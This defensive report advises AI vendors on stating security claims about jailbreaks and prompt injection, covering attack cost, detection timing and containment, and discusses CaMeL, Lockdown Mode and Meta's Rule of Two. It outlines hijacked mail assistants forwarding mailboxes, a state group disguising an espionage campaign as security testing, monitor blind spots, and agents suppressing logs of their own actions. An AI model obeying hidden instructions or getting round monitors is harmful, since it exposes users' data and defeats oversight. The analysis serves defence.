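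Jailbreaks still reduced performance on some tasks. On questions about cloning experiments, the average jailbreak reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy from 97% to 73%. In a preliminary test on longer biology tasks, where a version of the same model worked as an agent, nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by an average of 40%. The agents repeatedly stopped using the ciphers they had been told to use, so the test doesn't establish how well they would do under a better-designed attack.

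Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak lowers the quality of answers unless they have measured the loss for the particular model, jailbreak and task. Suppose the developer in the worked example assumes that worse answers will cut the funded group's chance of success by a third, from 30% to 20%. It would report that the assistant adds 0.10 successes a year. If the jailbreak leaves the answers intact, the true figure is 0.20, twice the reported figure.

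### Does a price excuse poor engineering?

A vendor that says its product costs $300 to break hasn't explained why it didn't fix the weakness. Critics could reasonably worry that cost claims let vendors present a known flaw as a business decision. Raff and colleagues describe an attack that made the antivirus program Cylance classify malware as harmless. The attack was a rediscovery of one on spam filters, and researchers had already proposed several defences against it. Stating what the attack cost would not have excused the failure to use those defences.

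One reply is to require vendors to meet a minimum standard first. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard sets one for jailbreaks that several developers already know how to block. Vendors could then make cost claims only about weaknesses that remain after the known fixes.

Protection beyond that minimum may not be worthwhile. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one, which is harder to fool but usually less accurate. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even ignoring the extra cost of training it. They advise most companies to look first for cheaper measures around the model, such as requiring a credit card to sign up or adding rules written by people.

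The 94.05% figure assumes that a mistake caused by an attacker costs the same as any other mistake. If it costs 100 times as much, the robust model is the better choice under the same formula even if its accuracy falls to about 47%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan abroad.

The result also depends on whose losses the vendor counts. If an attacker steals a customer's mail through a mail assistant, the vendor may lose one subscription while the customer loses a takeover bid. A cost claim answers the objection only if the vendor can show that it made the known fixes and counted its customers' losses when it decided to stop there.

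### What if one success is a catastrophe?

Cost may also seem the wrong measure when a single success would be intolerable. In the worked example, the safeguarded assistant helps novices succeed one extra time every 50 years on average. If each success killed 10,000 people, that would average 200 extra deaths a year, and few people would call the safeguards good enough.

The calculation can account for this because it includes the damage, D. The larger D is, the fewer extra successes the developer can accept, so in principle the developer only needs to set a stricter threshold.

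It may be impossible in practice to show that an assistant meets this standard. If a successful attack would kill a million people and the developer may add at most one expected death a year, the assistant can add no more than one successful attack every million years on average. An estimate that changes threefold depending on whether two or six novices persist can't support a claim that the rate is that low.

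Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. The safeguards in the worked example succeed because novices need help five times a week for months, so the delays add up. If a single answer were enough, the same safeguards would delay each novice by three days, which someone prepared to spend four weeks would accept. Under the policies in the safety case, a developer that can't bring its estimated risk below the threshold doesn't release the assistant.

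## State what will be detected, and how soon

An attacker who has the resources for an attack may still fail if someone notices it and intervenes in time. The time left to respond depends on how much the attacker still has to do when the alarm goes off, so a buyer can't judge a detection claim that gives only a probability. Planners of nuclear sites have an exact rule for combining detection with time, and most of it applies to a hosted model.

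### The rule for guarded sites

Security planning for a nuclear site starts with a design basis threat, a description of the attackers the site must be able to defeat. It covers details such as their number, weapons and tactics, and always includes an insider. For example, Sandia National Laboratories' *US Domestic Small Modular Reactor Physical Protection System Analysis* (2022) examined sabotage by four to eight outsiders. Testers can stage an attack described this specifically, which they couldn't do if the description said only "most attackers".

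After an alarm goes off, the remaining barriers have to delay the intruders for longer than the guards need to arrive. John Matter's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a text from an international training course, gives an example in which intruders want to destroy a pump and the guards need 120 seconds to respond.

| Step | Time it takes | Chance of detection at the end of the step | Time the intruders still need |
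|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 6 seconds | 10% | 308 seconds |
| Outer door | 84 seconds | 60% | 224 seconds |
| Wall | 120 seconds | 70% | 104 seconds |
| Inner door | 84 seconds | 90% | 20 seconds |
| Pump | 20 seconds | 100% | None |

Detection gets better further in, but it comes too late. After an alarm at the wall, the intruders need only 104 seconds to finish, and the guards arrive 16 seconds after that. Only the fence and the outer door count. The probability of interruption, meaning the chance that the guards arrive before the intruders destroy the pump, is therefore

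1 − (0.9 × 0.4) = 64%

where 0.9 and 0.4 are the chances of getting past the fence and the outer door unnoticed. The formula assumes that the two sensors fail independently.

In the course text, three upgrades together raise the probability to 99.7%: guards who arrive in 40 seconds, a pump that takes 50 seconds to destroy, and a 90% chance of detection at the outer door. The better door sensor alone would raise it to 91%. Either of the other two alone would raise it to 89%, because an alarm at the wall would then come early enough. Adding 30 seconds at the pump therefore helps as much here as having the guards arrive 80 seconds sooner. A fence that took an hour to cut would not help, because the alarm there goes off only when the intruders get through. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides, still lists "delay after detection" among its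 principles for barriers.

Analysts repeat the calculation for every route into the site and rate the site by its worst one, assuming attackers will find it. They use a response time the guards can reliably meet, which is longer than the average. An alarm counts only after someone has correctly judged it to be real. The guards must also win the fight, so planners need a separate estimate of that, often from mock attacks. Because all these inputs are uncertain, *A Probabilistic Expression for Physical Protection Performance* (Japan Atomic Energy Agency, 2014) ran 5,000 trials of an assault on a hypothetical site and gave the probability of interruption as a range.

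### The same timeline for a hosted model

| Guarded site | Hosted model |
|---|---|
| Design basis threat | The attackers the claim covers, with their skill, money and number of accounts |
| Alarm | A monitor flags a request or an account |
| Assessment | A reviewer decides whether the flag is right |
| Arrival of the guards | The operator blocks the request or bans the account |
| Remaining delay | The requests and hours the attacker still needs after the flag |
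| Defeat of the intruders | The attacker can't simply carry on from another account |

Suppose someone needs 40 answers from a chat assistant for a harmful project and asks for two a day, so the project takes 20 days. Each request has a 5% chance of raising a flag, and the operator takes three days to review a flag and ban the account. A flag must therefore come in the first 17 days, which cover 34 requests, for the ban to interrupt the project. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95^34, or 83%.

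If the same person asks for all 40 answers in one afternoon, the chance of a flag is still 87%, but the probability of interruption is zero. The operator could limit each account to four sensitive requests a day, which would stretch the project to ten days and bring the probability of interruption back up to 76%. Like the tougher pump, the limit adds delay after the alarm.

A mail assistant that obeys a hidden instruction can forward a mailbox within seconds. No human reviewer can respond that fast, so only an automatic block could interrupt the theft. A slower alert can still protect other customers if the attacker's messages go out over several days, because the operator can block the wording everywhere after the first theft. The vendor should then promise to limit the number of victims, and make clear that the first victim's mail will already have been stolen.

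### The chance of success before detection

An attacker who is still looking for a working jailbreak doesn't know how many attempts it will take. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and, independently, leads to a ban with probability q. The contest ends on the first attempt where at least one of these happens, and the chance of that on any attempt is p + q − pq. If a tie counts as the attacker's success, the attacker succeeds before detection with probability

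p ÷ (p + q − pq)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding (p) and a 5% chance of being detected (q), the attacker has about a 2% chance of succeeding before being detected. The attacker makes about 20 attempts on average before one succeeds or is detected. Without detection, the same attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually.

The 2% figure holds only if the ban takes effect at once. If a review takes a day and the attacker makes 500 more attempts in that time, the chance of success rises to 41%. An operator that measures how often it flags attacks but not how quickly it acts on the flags could easily overlook this increase.

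It also assumes that the attacker has only one account. With 50 fresh accounts, used one after another, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.0196)^50 ≈ 63%

To bring that below 10% through detection alone, the operator would have to raise q from 5% to about 47%.

Raising the price of an account may be easier. At these rates, an attacker needs about 51 accounts on average to get one success. That costs about $100 if an account costs $2, or about $10,000 if the operator checks identities and a usable account costs $200. Against an attacker who can replace banned accounts, the detection claim becomes a claim about the cost of an attack, and the operator has to support it with the price that attackers actually pay, including for stolen accounts. The operator can also link accounts, for example through a shared payment card, so that one ban exposes the others.

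The operator measures q by staging attacks. If it stages 30 independent attacks and notices all of them, it can say with 95% confidence that it notices at least 90% of attacks of that kind. The testers should try to hide as well as real attackers would, because a detection rate measured on testers who make no effort to hide is weak evidence of how often the operator would notice a state-sponsored group.

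### False alarms

Attackers are usually a tiny share of a service's users, so even an accurate monitor mostly flags innocent people. Suppose 100 of a million users are attackers. A monitor that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users is an attacker.

If the operator bans every flagged account automatically, about 10,000 customers lose their accounts. If staff spend ten minutes reviewing each case instead, the work takes almost 1,700 hours. They read the conversations of thousands of people who did nothing wrong, and attackers can finish what they started while their cases wait for review.

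Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help a lot, but the flagged users would still include 11 innocent users for every attacker. For half of the flagged users to be attackers, the detector would have to flag attackers at about 10,000 times the rate it flags other users. A defender looking for rare attackers faces the same problem as Herley's criminals, who look for rare victims worth robbing.

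Operators can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but that takes time. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, give the average time to detection as

Δ × (½ + ln(1/α) ÷ D)

where Δ is the time between checks, α is the tolerated level of false alarms, and D measures how much evidence each check provides. In their invented example, a trading agent that has gone wrong will break a limit on borrowing in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks it ten times a second, with α at one in 1,000, needs about 3.5 seconds to detect the problem and another 0.05 to react.

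Tightening α to one in a million would double the detection time to about 7 seconds. That is still fast enough here, but too slow to catch something that takes 5 seconds. If the monitor checked only every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes, and the agent would have broken the limit long before then.

An operator can avoid part of this trade-off by responding in stages. It might slow down an account or pause its riskiest actions at the first flag, and ban it only after a review. A wrong flag then delays an innocent user by a few minutes, and an attacker no longer has time to finish before the review.

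### Two disclosed campaigns

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It disclosed the campaign on 13 November.

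The investigation took ten days, and Anthropic banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic reported that the agent typically spent one to four hours finding and preparing to exploit a weakness, and two to six hours copying and sorting a database. A human operator needed only minutes to approve each stage. A response that takes days is too slow to interrupt such a theft, though it can stop the campaign from reaching more victims.

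Before Anthropic stopped the campaign, the group had taken login details, system configurations and other sensitive data. It had probably also given other teams access to some victims' systems. Banning the group's Claude accounts would not have removed that access, so Anthropic also had to notify the victims.

The operators had told Claude that they were security testers and had split the work into tasks that looked legitimate individually. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. A monitor that judged each request separately would have had little evidence of an attack. The public can't calculate how long the group went unnoticed, because Anthropic gave the date of detection but not the date the campaign began.

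In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's capabilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). According to Anthropic, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Just Security reports that OpenAI also told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

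Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a widely used and legitimate training method, and Fortune (2026) treats the line between wrongdoing and standard industry practice as disputed. This makes detection harder, because a single request made to copy a model can look exactly like a customer's. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*, the accounts used for copying also mixed these requests with ordinary ones.

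Someone copying a model gains a little from every answer, so the success-before-detection formula doesn't fit this attack. A better measure is how much each account obtains before the operator closes it, which here averaged about 670 exchanges. If every exchange had carried a 5% chance of an immediate ban, an account would have lasted about 20 exchanges, and the same amount of copying would have required 800,000 accounts.

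A detection claim about model copying should therefore state how many answers an attacker can collect before a ban, and it should also cover small campaigns. VPNCentral attributes 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. A monitor that mainly flags high volume would be more likely to miss the smaller campaign.

Neither case shows how good Anthropic's detection is overall. A catalogue entry for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 lists labels for 37 groups. A high number could mean that the company catches most attackers or that it has many of them. Only staged attacks could help show which.

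### What detection misses or can't undo

An attacker can practise where the operator isn't watching, such as on a model with published weights or on another company's service. For example, McKenzie and colleagues prepared an attack elsewhere that then worked on 33% of requests. If each attempt has that chance of succeeding and the operator still detects 5% of attempts, the attacker has a 91% chance of succeeding before being detected, compared with 2% for the attacker who had to practise on the target itself.

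Even a skilled monitoring team can't see the failed attempts on those other systems. Anthropic says it could see only the espionage group's use of Claude. Developers could share information about attackers with each other, but nobody can monitor what happens on an attacker's own machine.

Monitors can miss attacks on the operator's own service too. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors count destructive operations but don't record what they affect. An attacker could make the agent delete files from the main version of a program instead of a scratch copy, and the count would be the same either way. To detect this, the operator would need a monitor that records which files the agent changes, not more monitors of the same type.

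Detection can't take back information the attacker already has. If the operator finds out within an hour that someone has stolen a password, the victim can change it so that the stolen copy is worthless. Nobody can do that with a weapon design or the terms of a takeover bid. A promise to detect theft within an hour may therefore be enough for passwords but nearly useless for secrets that stay valuable once stolen.

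### Does detection push attackers towards irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that spending more on detection can increase the worst kind of harm. In their model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a route the defender can monitor and one that nobody can detect, with diminishing returns on each. As the defender spends more on detection, the monitored route yields less and the attacker shifts effort to the other one. In their numerical example, the share of effort on the undetectable route rises from 14% to almost 100%, and the harm done through it rises from 0.15 to 0.40 in the model's units.

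The result assumes that the attacker's total effort is fixed, so the attacker never gives up, runs out of accounts or gets arrested. This may reasonably describe a state that wants one particular target, but an opportunist who finds the easy route closed will often leave. In the example, if detection also made attackers reduce their total effort by more than 86%, harm through the undetectable route would fall too.

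In the same example, detection also reduces the attacker's total gain from 1.08 to 0.40, because the gain through the monitored route falls from 0.93 to almost nothing. The defender is worse off only if a unit of harm through the undetectable route is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a unit through the monitored one. That could easily be true if the monitored route leads to a few stolen passwords and the undetectable one to the collapse of a payment system, but the model doesn't establish it.

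Nagaraj and Lee assume that harm through the undetectable route is irreversible and that no amount of spending will make that route visible. In practice, irreversible actions are often easy to see. A mail assistant can't take back a message sent to a stranger, but its operator can log every outgoing message. If the operator watches outgoing mail closely, an attacker might switch to misleading the user about an invoice, which the user can still question before paying. Detection would then have pushed the attacker towards harm that is easier to prevent.

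Nagaraj and Lee also calculate that a defender with a fixed budget should spend nothing on detection once attackers are capable enough. In their example, the threshold is 2.46 on the model's scale of attacker capability. There would still be a threshold, at 3.69, if detection didn't shift any effort. Much of the advice therefore comes from other assumptions, including that spending on prevention reduces catastrophic harm faster than spending on detection reduces ordinary harm. They say their numbers are illustrative and nobody has yet measured the attacker's side, so a real defender can't tell which side of the threshold it is on.

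An operator that reports better detection should say which routes it monitors and whether attackers have moved to others. If an action does immediate, irreversible damage, the operator should require approval before the agent takes it, because even a perfect alarm would come too late.

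## State what an attacker cannot reach after a successful attack

A hijacked mail assistant can forward a mailbox before anyone reads the alert. The operator can plan for this by assuming the attack has worked and listing what the assistant could then read, send or change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts the tools, data, credentials and services a hijacked program can still reach, along with its effects on the outside world. The operator can promise to protect anything that isn't on the list, even if attackers fool the model every time.

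### Why the limits belong outside the model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends this approach because prompt injection may never be fully preventable. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by NCSC technical director David C, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and users' text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives everything as one stream and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy, meaning that outsiders can always trick it into misusing its authority.

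He advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use, and to constrain those tools with safeguards that don't rely on a language model. He also passes on the rule that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's message shouldn't be able to send mail from the finance director's account, because the stranger wouldn't be allowed to. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the job.

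Telling the model what not to do doesn't limit what an attacker can reach after a successful attack. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent instructed to open only user A's records. If the model makes a mistake or obeys an injection, it may request user B's records, and nothing else blocks the request. A login that works only for user A's records would block it. Akidau et al. also assume that the agent may try to suppress records of its own actions, so the operator has to keep the log where the agent can't change it.

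Written rules can also make an agent less useful. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested a file of security rules on four coding agents. With the file, OpenAI's Codex CLI passed 67.7% of the hidden tests of its code, compared with 99.0% without it. Codex CLI passed all of them with a neutral file, so the rules themselves probably caused the drop. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

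*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests limits outside the model by inserting the harmful action directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model. Some of these attacks failed even without a defence, for example because the agent hadn't yet loaded the data the attack needed. A tester should therefore confirm that an attack works without the limit before crediting the limit with stopping it.

### Two Lockdown Modes

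Apple and OpenAI both offer a setting called Lockdown Mode that disables some features to improve security. Apple announced its version in July 2022 as "extreme, optional protection" for the very small number of people who face grave, targeted threats, such as spyware that private companies develop for states (Apple, 2022). According to Apple's *Harden your devices against mercenary spyware with Lockdown Mode*, the setting blocks most message attachments other than images and turns off link previews and some complex web technologies.

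These restrictions mainly reduce the ways into the phone, and there is some evidence that they work. Apple said in March 2026 that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*. Amnesty International's security lab hadn't found one either. MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) adds that researchers at Citizen Lab, a group that investigates spyware, confirmed at least two attacks that the mode had blocked. Google researchers found spyware that stopped its attack when it detected the mode, apparently to avoid leaving traces. This is a good record against attackers who target a particular person's phone, but investigators can only count the attacks they discover, and they are most likely to miss those that leave no traces.

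OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, introduced in February 2026, instead restricts the ways data can leave. OpenAI designed it for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives at prominent organisations, and said most users don't need it. In June 2026, OpenAI extended the setting to personal accounts, including free ones, which Willison (2026) welcomed.

The setting turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads for data analysis, and prevents code written in ChatGPT's Canvas workspace from using the network. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages. ChatGPT also can't retrieve images from the web, which matters because a request for an image can carry data to the server that hosts it. The setting doesn't change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

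In company workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them to avoid untrusted apps and to block even trusted apps from making changes that an attacker might be able to see. In its view, reading from a trusted app carries less risk of leaking data, but the app may still supply the data an attacker wants.

OpenAI has softened its description of what Lockdown Mode achieves. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's February claim that the setting prevented the last stage of data theft by "deterministically preventing outbound network requests" that could carry data to an attacker. By early June, OpenAI had changed the wording to "limiting" such requests. On its current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the company says it aims to "substantially reduce" the risk but "does not guarantee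 data exfiltration cannot happen". The remaining risks the page lists are enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques.

In the February announcement, OpenAI also makes the narrower promise that browsing in Lockdown Mode sends no live requests outside its network. A single such request would disprove that promise, but OpenAI gives no number for the substantial reduction in risk it claims.

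OpenAI says it does not promise to keep injected text away from the model. A hidden instruction in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still corrupt an answer, so the setting would not stop an assistant from saying that a fraudulent invoice is genuine. Users can also turn the setting off for a single chat, and a corrupted answer could advise them to do so.

The advice that most users don't need Lockdown Mode makes more sense against targeted attackers than opportunistic ones, because anyone's assistant may read text planted on a public web page. Without Lockdown Mode, ordinary users have to rely on ChatGPT's other protections. OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that use the network and, according to its *Elevated Risk labels*, offers them outside its standard warranties, so customers who turn one on also get a weaker promise.

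### CaMeL: keep untrusted text away from decisions

An assistant that can't contact anyone outside is safer but often much less useful. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is an attempt to keep more of those functions. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split an assistant into two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it handles a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

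1. A planning model, which sees the user's request but not the email, writes a short program to fetch the email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model reads the email and returns an address. This model is quarantined, meaning it has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it.
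5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the address against a security policy. If Bob's address isn't already trusted, it can block the message or ask the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which was a weakness in Willison's original proposal. In CaMeL, the false address carries a tag showing it came from the email, so the policy can stop the message.

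CaMeL's policies cover individual actions better than whole tasks. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks a policy only when the program is about to use a tool, so it has no natural way to express a rule such as "tell the user about every meeting you cancelled before you finish". Their extension checks the whole program against such rules before running it.

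### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Researchers often use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, to measure how much a defence reduces usefulness. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that this version completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simpler defences.

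*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) measured the effect of the policies separately, on the 16 banking tasks. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67% or 71% of harmless runs, depending on the model. With them on, it completed 37.5% with either model. Fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly every attack even without the policies, when 1 of 240 completed attack runs succeeded with one model and 4 of 382 with the other. The policies stopped the rest, but they also reduced the number of harmless runs completed by almost half. They may be more useful against a targeted attacker, because the benchmark uses a fixed list of attacks, and someone who knew the design could concentrate on attacks that the fixed plan doesn't prevent.

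Strict policies cause such large losses because some legitimate tasks depend on untrusted text. A user may want the assistant to read a bill and pay the account listed on it. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents an agent whose planning model can approve such uses before it reads any outside text. This agent completed between 65% and 75% of harmless runs, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A similar attack succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and the researchers placed it outside their threat model. Users who tell an assistant to do whatever a document says give their authority to anyone who can edit it. A vendor should exclude such requests from its claim or prevent the assistant from accepting them.

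The choice of policy also greatly affects how many harmless tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced two data-flow policies with the same software, on top of AgentDojo's built-in defence. Both kept the attack success rate below 1%, but the agent completed 62.5% of harmless tasks under one and 33.2% under the other. With the built-in defence alone, it completed 83.7%.

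CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The researchers ran CaMeL without data policies, so these losses come only from having to plan before reading the data.

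CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. One agent may include outside text in its instructions to another, which then treats the text as coming from its user. In one test, three agents that each used CaMeL sent job applicants' details to an outside address. Across a larger set of attacks, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on every agent. The rate fell to zero when the agents had to pass outside text separately from instructions. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so these attacks were too weak to measure what CaMeL adds for that model.

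Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper in which researchers at IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere openly accept that their agents will be less useful. Their designs deliberately prevent agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Developers can apply a simpler rule without building an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and advises that an agent should have at most two of them in any one session:

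- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, although an attacker could still reach the assistant through a friend's hacked account. The developer could instead keep private data away from the assistant, or require a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient.

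Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session. For example, an agent might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before gaining that access.

Willison had earlier warned about a similar "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025), Willison preferred Meta's version because it also includes the ability to change things, and so covers damage as well as theft. He called it the best practical advice available while nobody had a reliable defence against prompt injection.

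He later objected to Meta's diagram, in a comment quoted in a copy of the discussion of *New prompt injection papers*. The diagram had marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as "safe", but that combination could do harm even without private data. For example, a hijacked agent with no access to the user's files could still fill in web forms with spam.

Meta supports the Rule of Two with reasoning and examples, not measurements, and warns that following it isn't enough on its own. The rule is meant to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection and doesn't cover lesser ones, such as false information in an answer. A vendor that follows it should say which of the three properties its assistant lacks, because "complies with the Rule of Two" could describe three very different products.

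### Remove one permission at a time

Suppose an assistant can read one employee's mail and calendar, send and delete mail, invite people to meetings, change or cancel meetings, and open any web page. It shows its answers as plain text, without images or links. An outsider has gained full control of it through a hidden instruction. The vendor removes permissions step by step, enforcing each removal with software outside the model that checks every action. Each row includes all the removals above it.

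| Permission removed | What a hijacked assistant can still do | Claim that becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leak mail through messages, web requests or invitations; deceive colleagues; delete mail; cancel meetings; mislead the user | The assistant's login can't open another employee's mailbox. |
| Mail to outside addresses | Leak mail through web requests or invitations, and do the other damage | The assistant can't email anyone outside the company. |
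| Live web access, leaving only stored pages | Leak mail through invitations, and do the other damage | The assistant can't send data to an outside website. |
| Invitations and meeting updates to outsiders | Deceive colleagues, delete mail, cancel meetings, mislead the user | The assistant can't send mail or calendar content outside the company. |
| Mail, invitations and meeting updates to colleagues | Delete mail, cancel meetings, mislead the user | The assistant can't send anything to anyone except its user. |
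| Deleting mail and changing the calendar | Mislead the user | The assistant can't send, delete or change anything. |

The first claim is true only if the vendor gave the assistant a login for a single mailbox. If the assistant uses an administrator's login, one hidden instruction could expose the whole company's mail.

Most buyers want a guarantee that no mail leaves the company. That claim is true only once the vendor has closed all three exits, because a hijacked assistant can send everything through any exit left open. The vendor also has to cover meeting updates, since adding text to an existing meeting could send that text to any outside guests.

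Each removal also makes the assistant less useful. After the first three, the assistant can't answer customers, look up today's prices or arrange a meeting with a client. After all five, it can only read and summarise. That may suit a finance director whose mailbox is an attractive target, but a salesperson would probably turn the protection off.

The vendor could still let the assistant email outsiders under a policy like CaMeL's, which allows only addresses the user has provided. It could then claim that a hidden instruction can't add a recipient. But the attacker may be a supplier the user asked the assistant to reply to, and could hide an instruction to include confidential figures in the reply. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a plausible email can likewise carry secrets out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, if the sandbox allows outgoing mail. The policy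 therefore also has to check whether the recipient may read the contents.

The fraudulent invoice is still a risk in the last row. The assistant can't pay the invoice, but it can tell the user that the invoice is genuine and urgent. The company could require a second employee to confirm by phone any change to a supplier's bank details, which would limit the damage even if the assistant convinced the user.

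### How containment fails

The vendor may overlook a channel. An address inside the company may belong to a mailing list with outside members, or to a colleague whose own assistant can send mail anywhere. If a later version of the app shows images in answers, the user's device may request them from an attacker's server even though the assistant has no web access. In each case, the claim that no mail leaves the company would become false without anyone changing the assistant's permissions.

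Users may also approve harmful requests, so a vendor that requires approval can promise only that nothing leaves without it. Willison worries that people who constantly have to confirm actions will end up approving all of them, and notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message when he was jet-lagged. Containment then depends on how often the user makes a mistake. If a user wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests, an attacker who gets 15 independent requests in front of that user has a 54% chance of success.

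The software that enforces the boundary may have bugs or be misconfigured. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once the program had inserted it into longer text. A policy that relied on the interpreter's trust tags could then allow an action it was meant to block. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests in misconfigured environments. To catch such errors, testers need to take the assistant's place in the configuration customers use, try to send a harmless marked message through every exit, and check from outside whether it arrives.

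## Write the full statement and keep it true

The vendor of the mail assistant may by now have an attack success rate, a cost, a detection rate and a list of things a hijacked assistant can't reach. Buyers can rely on these results only if they know the conditions under which each one holds. "Our assistant is robust to prompt injection" gives them no conditions at all. A complete statement has ten fields:

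- the asset, including the version and settings of the product
- the attacker's aims, resources, access and number of attempts
- the kind of claim: prevention, cost, detection or containment
- the quantity promised, with its uncertainty
- the test behind it
- the assumptions
- the attackers the claim excludes
- the harm to expect if the claim fails
- the date of the test and the date the claim expires
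- the events that void the claim before then

### The mail assistant's statement

The vendor could replace its one sentence with the entries below. All the figures are illustrative. These fields apply to every claim:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | The mail and calendar of each user of version 4.2 on default settings, which allow only stored web pages and no messages or invitations to outside addresses |
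| Assumptions | The attacker has no employee's password. The customer keeps the default settings. Internal addresses don't forward to outsiders. The model's supplier announces changes. |
| Attackers excluded | States, the customer's own employees, and staff of the vendor or the model's supplier |
| Harm if a claim fails | A hijacked assistant can delete mail, cancel meetings, write to colleagues and mislead the user. Deleted mail is recoverable for 30 days, but a payment made on false advice may not be. If containment fails, the attacker may get the whole mailbox. |
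| Date | Tests ended on 1 October 2026. The claims expire on 1 January 2027. |
| Voiding events | A new model, a published attack that works, a new tool or permission, a cheaper attacker |

The other fields differ between the mass attacker and the targeted one:

| Claim | Attacker | Promise | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Anyone who sends a mailbox up to 15 published injections | Fewer than 1 in 100 such attackers get the assistant to obey. | 300 trials of 15 messages each, with no success |
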